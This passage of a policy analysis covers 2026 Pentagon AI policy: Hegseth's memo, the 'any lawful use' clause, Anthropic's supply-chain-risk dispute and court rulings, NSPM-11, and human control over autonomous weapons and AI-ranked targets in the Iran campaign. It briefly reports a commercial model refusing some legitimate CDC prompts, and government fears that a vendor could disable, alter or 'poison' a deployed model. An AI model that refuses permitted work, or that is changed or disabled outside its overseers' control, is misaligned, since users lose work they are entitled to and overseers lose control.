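Much of the lapse in these commitments came before the January 2026 strategy. The Pathway was late under Hicks, and the council stopped meeting in the last months of the Biden administration. The department must also have missed its first completion goal in that period, since it still hadn't reached that level in April 2026. The reorganization that officials cited as a reason for leaving positions empty followed Feinberg's August 2025 order.

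The memo makes a recovery less likely. Hegseth asked for measures of speed, usage and mission impact, but not of whether any project follows the Ethical Principles. That will make it hard for a small division with seven empty positions to get a busy project leader's attention.

### Did Hegseth drop ethics, or only the slogans?

Defense One said in its headline that ethics were "out", and correctly noted that Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the ethical use of AI. But it also counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate, which goes further than the memo does. His list of blockers includes testing and security approvals but not ethics, and he redefines Responsible AI in a separate paragraph instead of abolishing it.

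Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticized the memo for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This criticism is mostly fair, but the memo also measures mission impact, which could include reliability if the CDAO defined it that way.

The first argument for Hegseth's position is that his definition still requires the military to use AI lawfully, and the law of war still requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions in attack. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* also promised systems that are "objective and mission-focused". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael has argued that the department historically used too little AI. Someone who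 agrees with Michael could reasonably question whether the Pathway's 64 tasks, many of them unfinished after four years, had made any military system safer. The early complaint that the principles were vague also supports Hegseth's position, because removing a vague promise may change very little.

The law doesn't cover everything in the principles, which weakens this defense. Suppose an AI agent that orders spare parts starts sending them to the wrong bases, and nobody can find out why or turn it off. This would break no rule about attacks on civilians, but it could ground aircraft in a war. The traceable and governable principles were written for such cases. The first Trump administration adopted the principles because it thought the existing legal framework left new questions open.

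A lawful-use standard also depends on who interprets the law. Defense One noted that lawmakers were already questioning the administration's interpretation, for example over attacks on unarmed boats. The principles don't solve this problem, but they give officers and engineers a reason to object to a badly tested system without having to prove that using it would be illegal.

Neglect threatens the principles more than repeal does. Project leaders who fall behind schedule have to face Feinberg and Michael within a month, but those who never record where a model's training data came from may not have to explain the omission to anyone before the assessments that Congress requires by 2028. If the system has fewer than 500 users, they may not have to explain it even then.

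## What does "any lawful use" change for companies that sell AI to the military?

The paragraph in which Hegseth redefined Responsible AI also contains his main order to AI companies. Those that sell to the Pentagon can no longer forbid lawful military uses of their models. Anthropic refused, and the dispute over contract terms led to a presidential ban and two court cases.

### What companies and the Pentagon agreed in 2025

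In 2025 the CDAO signed agreements with four developers of frontier models: OpenAI in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, Breaking Defense reported. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, which the department would pay in full only if it used all its options. The department wanted the companies to help it build AI agents for many kinds of mission, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*.

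AI companies normally attach a usage policy to their models. Anthropic's is the best documented because it became evidence in a lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin described it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the commercial version of its model, Claude, to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

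Claude Gov, the version the department has used since March 2025, had looser limits. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and couldn't see how the department was using Claude, so it depended on the department to keep its word.

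The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work and awarded the company its $200 million agreement.

### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wrote in January that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language in any contract through which it buys AI services. The Department of War memo assigns this job to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, though some press reports named another office.

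The order covers AI services beyond frontier models and weapons, such as a tool for sorting job applications. Hegseth doesn't explain whether officials must rewrite existing contracts, though "any" contract suggests that they must.

He also leaves open whether "any lawful use" only bars a company from objecting to a lawful use or also requires it to supply a model that won't refuse lawful requests. The department can remove a usage policy by changing a contract, but that doesn't change how the developer trained the model. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

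Holland & Knight advised contractors to expect the second meaning to matter. The firm saw a conflict between the clause and common safety guardrails, and thought some companies might need separate products for military and other customers. Companies would also have to check the clause against their promises to other customers and their duties under export law.

The department doesn't appear to have published a finished standard clause or announced whether it met the July deadline. But it was already demanding these terms before the memo. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

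### One request under both sets of terms

Suppose a military intelligence office is looking for people who may be passing information about a naval base to a foreign government. It buys commercial records of phone locations and web browsing for everyone in the nearby city. It then wants Claude to combine them into a profile of each resident and flag suspicious behavior.

Even if every purchase was legal, the office shouldn't do this under Anthropic's usage policy, because profiling a whole city is mass surveillance of Americans. It could ask Anthropic for an exception, use other software or limit the search to a few suspects. If the office went ahead anyway, Claude might well do the work without Anthropic knowing. The company could complain of a breach of contract only if it found out later.

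Under an "any lawful use" clause, the office asks its own lawyers whether the search is legal. They check the Constitution, privacy statutes and the government's rules on gathering intelligence about Americans. If they find the search illegal, the clause doesn't permit it, the same result as under the usage policy. If they approve it, the office can go ahead even if Anthropic objects.

The clause therefore matters most where the law is permissive or unclear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this search is such a case. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant. AI could then combine scattered records, each harmless alone, into a picture of anyone's life.

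### From contract talks to a blacklist

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks in 2025 but kept the two prohibitions. Starting in December, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that when used for surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

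Michael thought Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions. He later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

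On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

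The department sent new contract language that week, but Anthropic said the changes made "virtually no progress" on the two prohibited uses, according to Fortune (2026). Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He called the department's demand "a simple, common-sense request", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

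Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would stop a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

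Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Around the same time, Central Command was using Claude in its campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

Anthropic stood to lose much more than a $200 million agreement. It estimated that the government's measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

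### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth based the designation on two laws with similar wording. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
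| Court | Federal district court in California | Appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

Lin, the California judge, had temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In August she ruled that Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with it.

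By then, the government had little evidence of danger left. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that an installed model is static and that the company can't access, alter or shut it down. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin took the changing explanations, the hurried paperwork and Michael's friendly email as signs that the stated reasons were a pretext.

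In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to decide the case quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). It upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

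Katsas read "manipulate" to include any deliberate control over how a product works, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. So the company could deny the military a function it needs, even without a secret off switch. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but he found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

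Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to target people who use deception to subvert a system, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaces Anthropic must also agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, shared her concern, writing in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had turned a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a possible way to coerce suppliers. Frazier objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

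Both rulings can stand legally, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagree about the government's motive. Katsas gives a good account of how the dispute began, because the department had been asking for the same contract term for months, but Lin better explains why it escalated. If Hegseth had only wanted models without usage restrictions, he could have ended the contract and bought from someone else without telling every military supplier to cut its ties with Anthropic.

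Neither judge decided whether "any lawful use" is a legal or sensible contract term. Lin said the department was free to choose its vendors, and her ruling lets it end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. But the appeals ruling makes the clause much more powerful, because a company that refuses it now risks a security designation as well as losing the sale.

Hegseth's own 30-day rule also increases the risk that Katsas described. A department that replaces its models soon after each new release depends more on its vendors' next versions than one that keeps a tested model for a year.

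### What the rulings mean for contractors

Government lawyers interpreted the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his post. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. A contractor with a general license could use Claude to write software for a military system, unless the department objected separately.

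After the appeals ruling, however, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may do so even where the law doesn't require it, because removing one AI tool is cheaper than risking a defense contract. The designation could then have some of the effect that Lin said Hegseth had no authority to order.

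On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

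The court apparently hadn't answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed earlier rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases aren't many, but the other judges could also use the argument in Henderson's dissent to change the result.

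### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as Anthropic's relationship with it broke down. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked message that the government later cited in court. The message is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because it came from a rival.

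Even less is known about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. According to Amodei, the department had said it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". It has kept Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil and added xAI's Grok, so both companies have presumably agreed to some version of the clause. In late February, more than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits similar to Anthropic's, Fortune reported.

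The exact wording could matter a lot. One company might accept the clause unconditionally, while another might accept it with a statement that current law already forbids certain kinds of surveillance. Both could truthfully say they allow all lawful uses, but the second would have a stronger case if the government later changed its interpretation of the law.

On 1 May 2026, the department went from one frontier vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry link this change to the dispute with Anthropic, the first frontier company on classified networks. They don't say whether the eight include Anthropic, which the department was trying to remove.

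The expansion weakened every vendor's bargaining position. When the military depended on Claude for its most secret work, losing Claude would have been very disruptive, which may be why Michael kept negotiating even after the designation. Now that the military has eight vendors, a company that refuses the clause may lose its military business without stopping the use it objects to, because another vendor can supply a similar model.

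### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

The best argument for the clause is democratic. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer for their orders through the chain of command. Anthropic's executives are unelected and can change the company's usage policy when they like. Many people approve of Anthropic's two prohibitions but might object if a company refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

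Usage policies could also cause practical problems in a war. A command using models from eight vendors would have to follow eight sets of rules. People can reasonably disagree about what "mass surveillance" covers, and an officer under fire can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide.

Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown turned out to be unfounded for Claude models already on military systems. But a company could shut down a model that it runs on its own servers, and any vendor can refuse to supply its next version. The Pentagon has good reason to want a guarantee against both, even if it accepts some limits on use.

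The first argument against the clause is that the law has gaps. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before anyone could cheaply analyze millions of people's records, so a search can be legal because Congress never considered it. As with Hegseth's definition of Responsible AI, what the clause allows also depends on who interprets the law, and the government's lawyers work for the officials who want to use the model.

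Vendors may also understand their models' weaknesses better than their customers do. Amodei thought autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but objected that current models weren't reliable enough. He offered to work with the department to improve them, but said it hadn't accepted.

This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to listen to vendors, but a weaker reason to let them decide how their models are used. The Pentagon could require companies to disclose known failures and then have its own testers set limits on use. But its central testing office has shrunk while its list of models has grown, which makes vendors' warnings more valuable. Expertise also does less to justify Anthropic's limit on surveillance. That limit is mostly a moral and political judgment, since a perfectly reliable model would be even better at mass surveillance.

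If the department has no interest in the two prohibited uses, as Parnell said, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it very little. The dispute was mostly about who decides how the military can use a model. Hegseth was willing to give up a model he admired rather than let a company make that decision.

But people who agree with him on that question can still oppose the designation. A lawyer for Anthropic told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Declining to buy the model would protect the chain of command just as well, without punishing a company for stating its terms openly.

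Congress could settle much of the argument by legislating on the uses themselves. If it banned the use of AI to profile Americans in bulk, "any lawful use" would no longer include that profiling, whichever company supplied the model. Elected officials would have made the decision, as Hegseth wants, and Anthropic would have one of the limits it asked for.

### How Trump made this national policy

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Trump doesn't use the phrase "any lawful use" in it, but he adopts much of Hegseth's reasoning and promises to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command".

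Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A company also can't materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements go further than Hegseth's order because they cover technical control as well as contract terms.

It is less clear whether the rule forbids a usage policy like Anthropic's, which the company had no technical means to enforce. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks it does. The firm told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that Trump had ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

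Trump instructed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including their work as subcontractors. A company that openly refuses one clause might not meet that description, but few will want to take the risk. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

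Trump also criticized earlier administrations for creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to update their buying procedures so they can quickly add the most advanced models from several companies. This should protect them if a vendor goes bankrupt, falls behind or refuses a contract term.

NSPM-11 makes Hegseth's approach harder to reverse. A new defense secretary could withdraw the January memo but would still have to follow the president's policy. A future president could replace NSPM-11, as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum.

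In NSPM-11, Trump addressed one of Anthropic's concerns by forbidding agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and making commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. But Anthropic had asked for a limit on surveillance that is currently legal, and this ban doesn't cover it. NSPM-11 also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so neither a vendor nor a person under surveillance could sue the government solely for violating the ban.

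## What does "AI-first" warfighting mean for human control of weapons?

Anthropic's other limit was on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which doesn't ban them or require a person to approve every strike. Hegseth doesn't mention the directive in the January memo, but his plans for AI-first warfighting make its gaps more important.

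### From better decisions to redesigned tactics

The 2023 strategy was mainly meant to help leaders and warfighters make "rapid, well-informed decisions", as the Department of the Air Force summarizes it. They would get better information sooner but could otherwise work much as before.

In the Department of War memo, Hegseth tells the military to "put aside legacy approaches to combat". One of his projects, Agent Network, is to help commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying and tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking, and checking the damage.

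Suppose an enemy radar threatens American aircraft. Under the 2023 approach, software might spot the radar in satellite images within seconds, and then an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would handle it as usual. If a staff redesigned the process around AI, an agent might find the radar, match it to the nearest armed drone and draft the strike order. An officer would approve the order, or perhaps only watch for mistakes.

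Hegseth doesn't tell anyone to remove the officer, but he judges the seven flagship projects partly by their "operational cycle-time", which human review lengthens. A team that cuts an hour of review will look better in its monthly report even if the hour was useful. The department also wanted faster kill chains in 2023, so the contrast with that year isn't complete.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

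Deputy Secretary Ash Carter issued the directive in 2012, and Hicks approved the current version in January 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after someone switches it on. The 2012 definition, which FAS quoted, used "human operator", but the new version defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

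A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific target group. So a drone that an operator sends against five particular tanks is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, even though a person chose the valley and the model.

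Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can step in and stop them before they do unacceptable damage. These examples show how the rules probably apply:

| Example | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a ship that its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun shoots down a salvo of missiles by itself while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed ship against equipment |
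| A drone searches a valley for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Software at a headquarters suggests buildings to bomb | Probably not a weapon system | No |

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. For example, a sailor facing 30 incoming missiles can't approve each shot, while an officer planning to strike a building near a hospital may have days to think.

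Other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, it must stop or request more instructions. Operators must have controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Any AI in the weapon must also comply with the Ethical Principles of 2020 and the Responsible AI Pathway of 2022.

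Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve both times. The third approval comes from the research under secretary, currently Emil Michael, before development and from the acquisition under secretary before fielding.

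Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the department exempts three groups from this review:

- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people on them from sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling electronics.

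The exemption for uncrewed vehicles may be broader than it looks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have a gun to "defend" itself and fire it at tanks it encountered. Tanks count as equipment even though they usually have people inside.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still pass its tests and allow for human judgment.

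Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the directive in 2023, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and by 2023 officials would no longer comment on specific weapons. This makes it hard to know how strict the reviewers are, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

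### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

American policy allows the department to approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person authorizing each attack. People often assume that the policy requires such a person, known as a "human in the loop", but the directive doesn't use that phrase. It also doesn't always require a "human on the loop", someone who supervises the weapon and can stop it.

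Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. One told CNN, in a 2026 report carried by KTVZ, that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such statement, though the claim may accurately describe what the military has done so far. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, was closer to the directive's wording in The Washington Times (2024). He raised the question of whether a human would be in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

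The directive doesn't require "meaningful human control" either. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the department should adopt that standard, which would be a real change in policy. Britain has chosen another phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, so adopting it wouldn't settle much by itself. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes a demanding version, in which a person must be able to understand, veto and answer for each use of force. A missile defense system in automatic mode would probably fail that test, yet many people who dislike autonomous weapons would want a ship under attack to have such a system.

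Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US doesn't currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons, and found no reports of the military deploying any. This may well be right about current practice, but the senior review exists so that officials can approve such weapons.

### What does the memo leave commanders with?

Hegseth neither cites nor rescinds the directive in the January memo, and CNN confirmed that it was still in effect. Commanders must therefore use autonomous weapons in line with how the department designed, tested and approved them. A commander cannot switch a semi-autonomous drone to autonomous mode without the necessary approval, even though one of the memo's headings is "Speed wins".

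But Hegseth's other orders make the directive less secure. His Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and the directive isn't a statute. Taken literally, this would let a board under Michael waive the senior review, and perhaps even the standard of human judgment, which the directive doesn't let the deputy secretary waive. There is no public sign that the board has tried to waive either.

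Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. The CDAO presumably can't rewrite the directive alone, because the directive belongs to the under secretary for policy and covers every kind of autonomy, with or without AI. But the CDAO issues the guidance on testing AI in weapons, so it could change what the directive's requirements mean in practice.

The rule that new models should be in use within 30 days of release would be very hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Under the directive, an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes still need tests to make sure they haven't weakened important safety features. The department could keep frequently updated models out of the software that selects targets or make the reviews much faster, but Hegseth doesn't tell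 commanders which he wants.

### Why AI that proposes targets may fall outside the directive

The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which leaves out much of the AI that militaries use most. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a repost of another outlet's story, quotes a defense official on one possible use. Staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets to rank, and people would then check its recommendations on which to strike first.

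If a pilot bombs the building at the top of that list, a person has selected the target and an ordinary weapon has hit it. The AI system hasn't fired anything, so no one had to put it through the directive's tests.

The directive's boundary is a little odd. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes suggesting targets to an operator and ranking those already selected, so the directive would probably cover ranking software built into a drone's controls. But it probably wouldn't cover the same software on a headquarters computer that serves hundreds of weapons, where one error could do much more damage.

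In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. That distinction is useful, but AI can shape a decision without controlling it. Suppose a program scores 3,000 buildings and shows an officer the top 50. The officer can reject all 50 but never sees the other 2,950, and may not know why a school scored the same as a barracks.

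Human planning has some protection against this kind of mistake. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that many people with different expertise take part and check one another's work. An AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how the system reached its answer.

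The law of war still applies to these strikes, and the Army's targeting manual makes commanders the final approval authority, according to Global Security Review. But these rules govern the person who decides and don't cover the quality of the software that selects what that person sees. The Ethical Principles require tests of such software, but GAO's survey of ten AI systems showed that the department applies the principles unevenly.

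### How the military used AI against Iran

The US began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, at the end of February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth signed the memo. The campaign's main AI tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

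Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces hit about the same number in that time, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The total reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

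Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers in war, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "almost impossible" without AI. Retired General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that AI could help so much because staff in his time left a lot of intelligence unused, with too few analysts to process it.

These numbers are a better measure of the campaign's size than of AI's share in it. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many of the 13,000 strikes began with an AI recommendation, how many recommendations people rejected or how many were wrong. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that users went through 20 billion tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) a day, but staff could have used many of those to summarize reports or plan fuel deliveries.

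Even the models' roles are unclear. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in a sworn court declaration that AI had helped the military aim 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* credits xAI's Grok, while Task & Purpose's report on the same declaration credits AI in general. Stanley gave the declaration to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data facilities, so he had a reason to emphasize Grok's role.

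### How carefully did people check the targets?

Cooper said during the campaign that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That assurance is important, but it doesn't cover how long each decision took or what information the person had.

A high number of targets doesn't prove that the checks were careless. If each target takes one reviewer an hour, 1,000 targets a day would require about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, which a large headquarters could manage. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a book about Project Maven that puts Maven's later pace at 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, the military would need about 208 reviewers on duty at all times, or much shorter reviews.

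The most troubling case is a strike that hit an elementary school in Minab and reportedly killed about 120 children, according to Wondrasek. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether AI or a person proposed the school as a target, or whether both relied on the same bad information. An investigator could find out only if the military kept a record of what the software recommended and what its users checked.

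In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, similarly argues in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that when people and machines work at very different speeds, the technology may start to drive human decisions, even with tight safeguards.

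The military has made Maven more important since the war began. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered it made a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September all the combatant commands were using it, and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). He also wanted planners to be able to compare an operation with a 90-day picture of their munitions stocks. Maven would then influence decisions about which targets the military has enough munitions to attack, as well as showing where they are.

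### What changed in targeting doctrine?

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how the services choose and strike targets together. It didn't announce the change, which Bloomberg reported on 25 June after seeing internal documents, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

The new doctrine includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which it treats as a development from today's human-in-the-loop systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and adds material on reducing harm to civilians. Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine ends the assumption that "a human always pulls the trigger".

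That conclusion may go too far. An AI system that sends a surveillance drone to look at a suspicious truck has also "initiated an action", without hurting anyone. Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders can't tell which actions the phrase is meant to cover. Doctrine also doesn't replace Directive 3000.09, so an autonomous weapon would still need any approval the directive requires.

Still, this is the clearest sign so far that the military is preparing for people to supervise parts of the kill chain instead of approving each step. It fits Hegseth's order to rethink tactics around AI, though the public reports don't show that his memo caused it.

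### The overdue revision of the directive

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026, 90 days from 5 June, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. By early December, the department didn't appear to have published a revised version or explained the delay. It may have finished one and kept it internal, though it made the 2023 version public.

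An annual review makes sense for a policy on technology that changes this quickly. The previous two versions were more than ten years apart. But in NSPM-11, Trump also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and critics feared officials would treat the senior review as one of them.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked six questions about how a new directive would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians, and requested answers by 26 June. He also asked about recommendations from AI decision-support systems, which the current directive probably doesn't cover.

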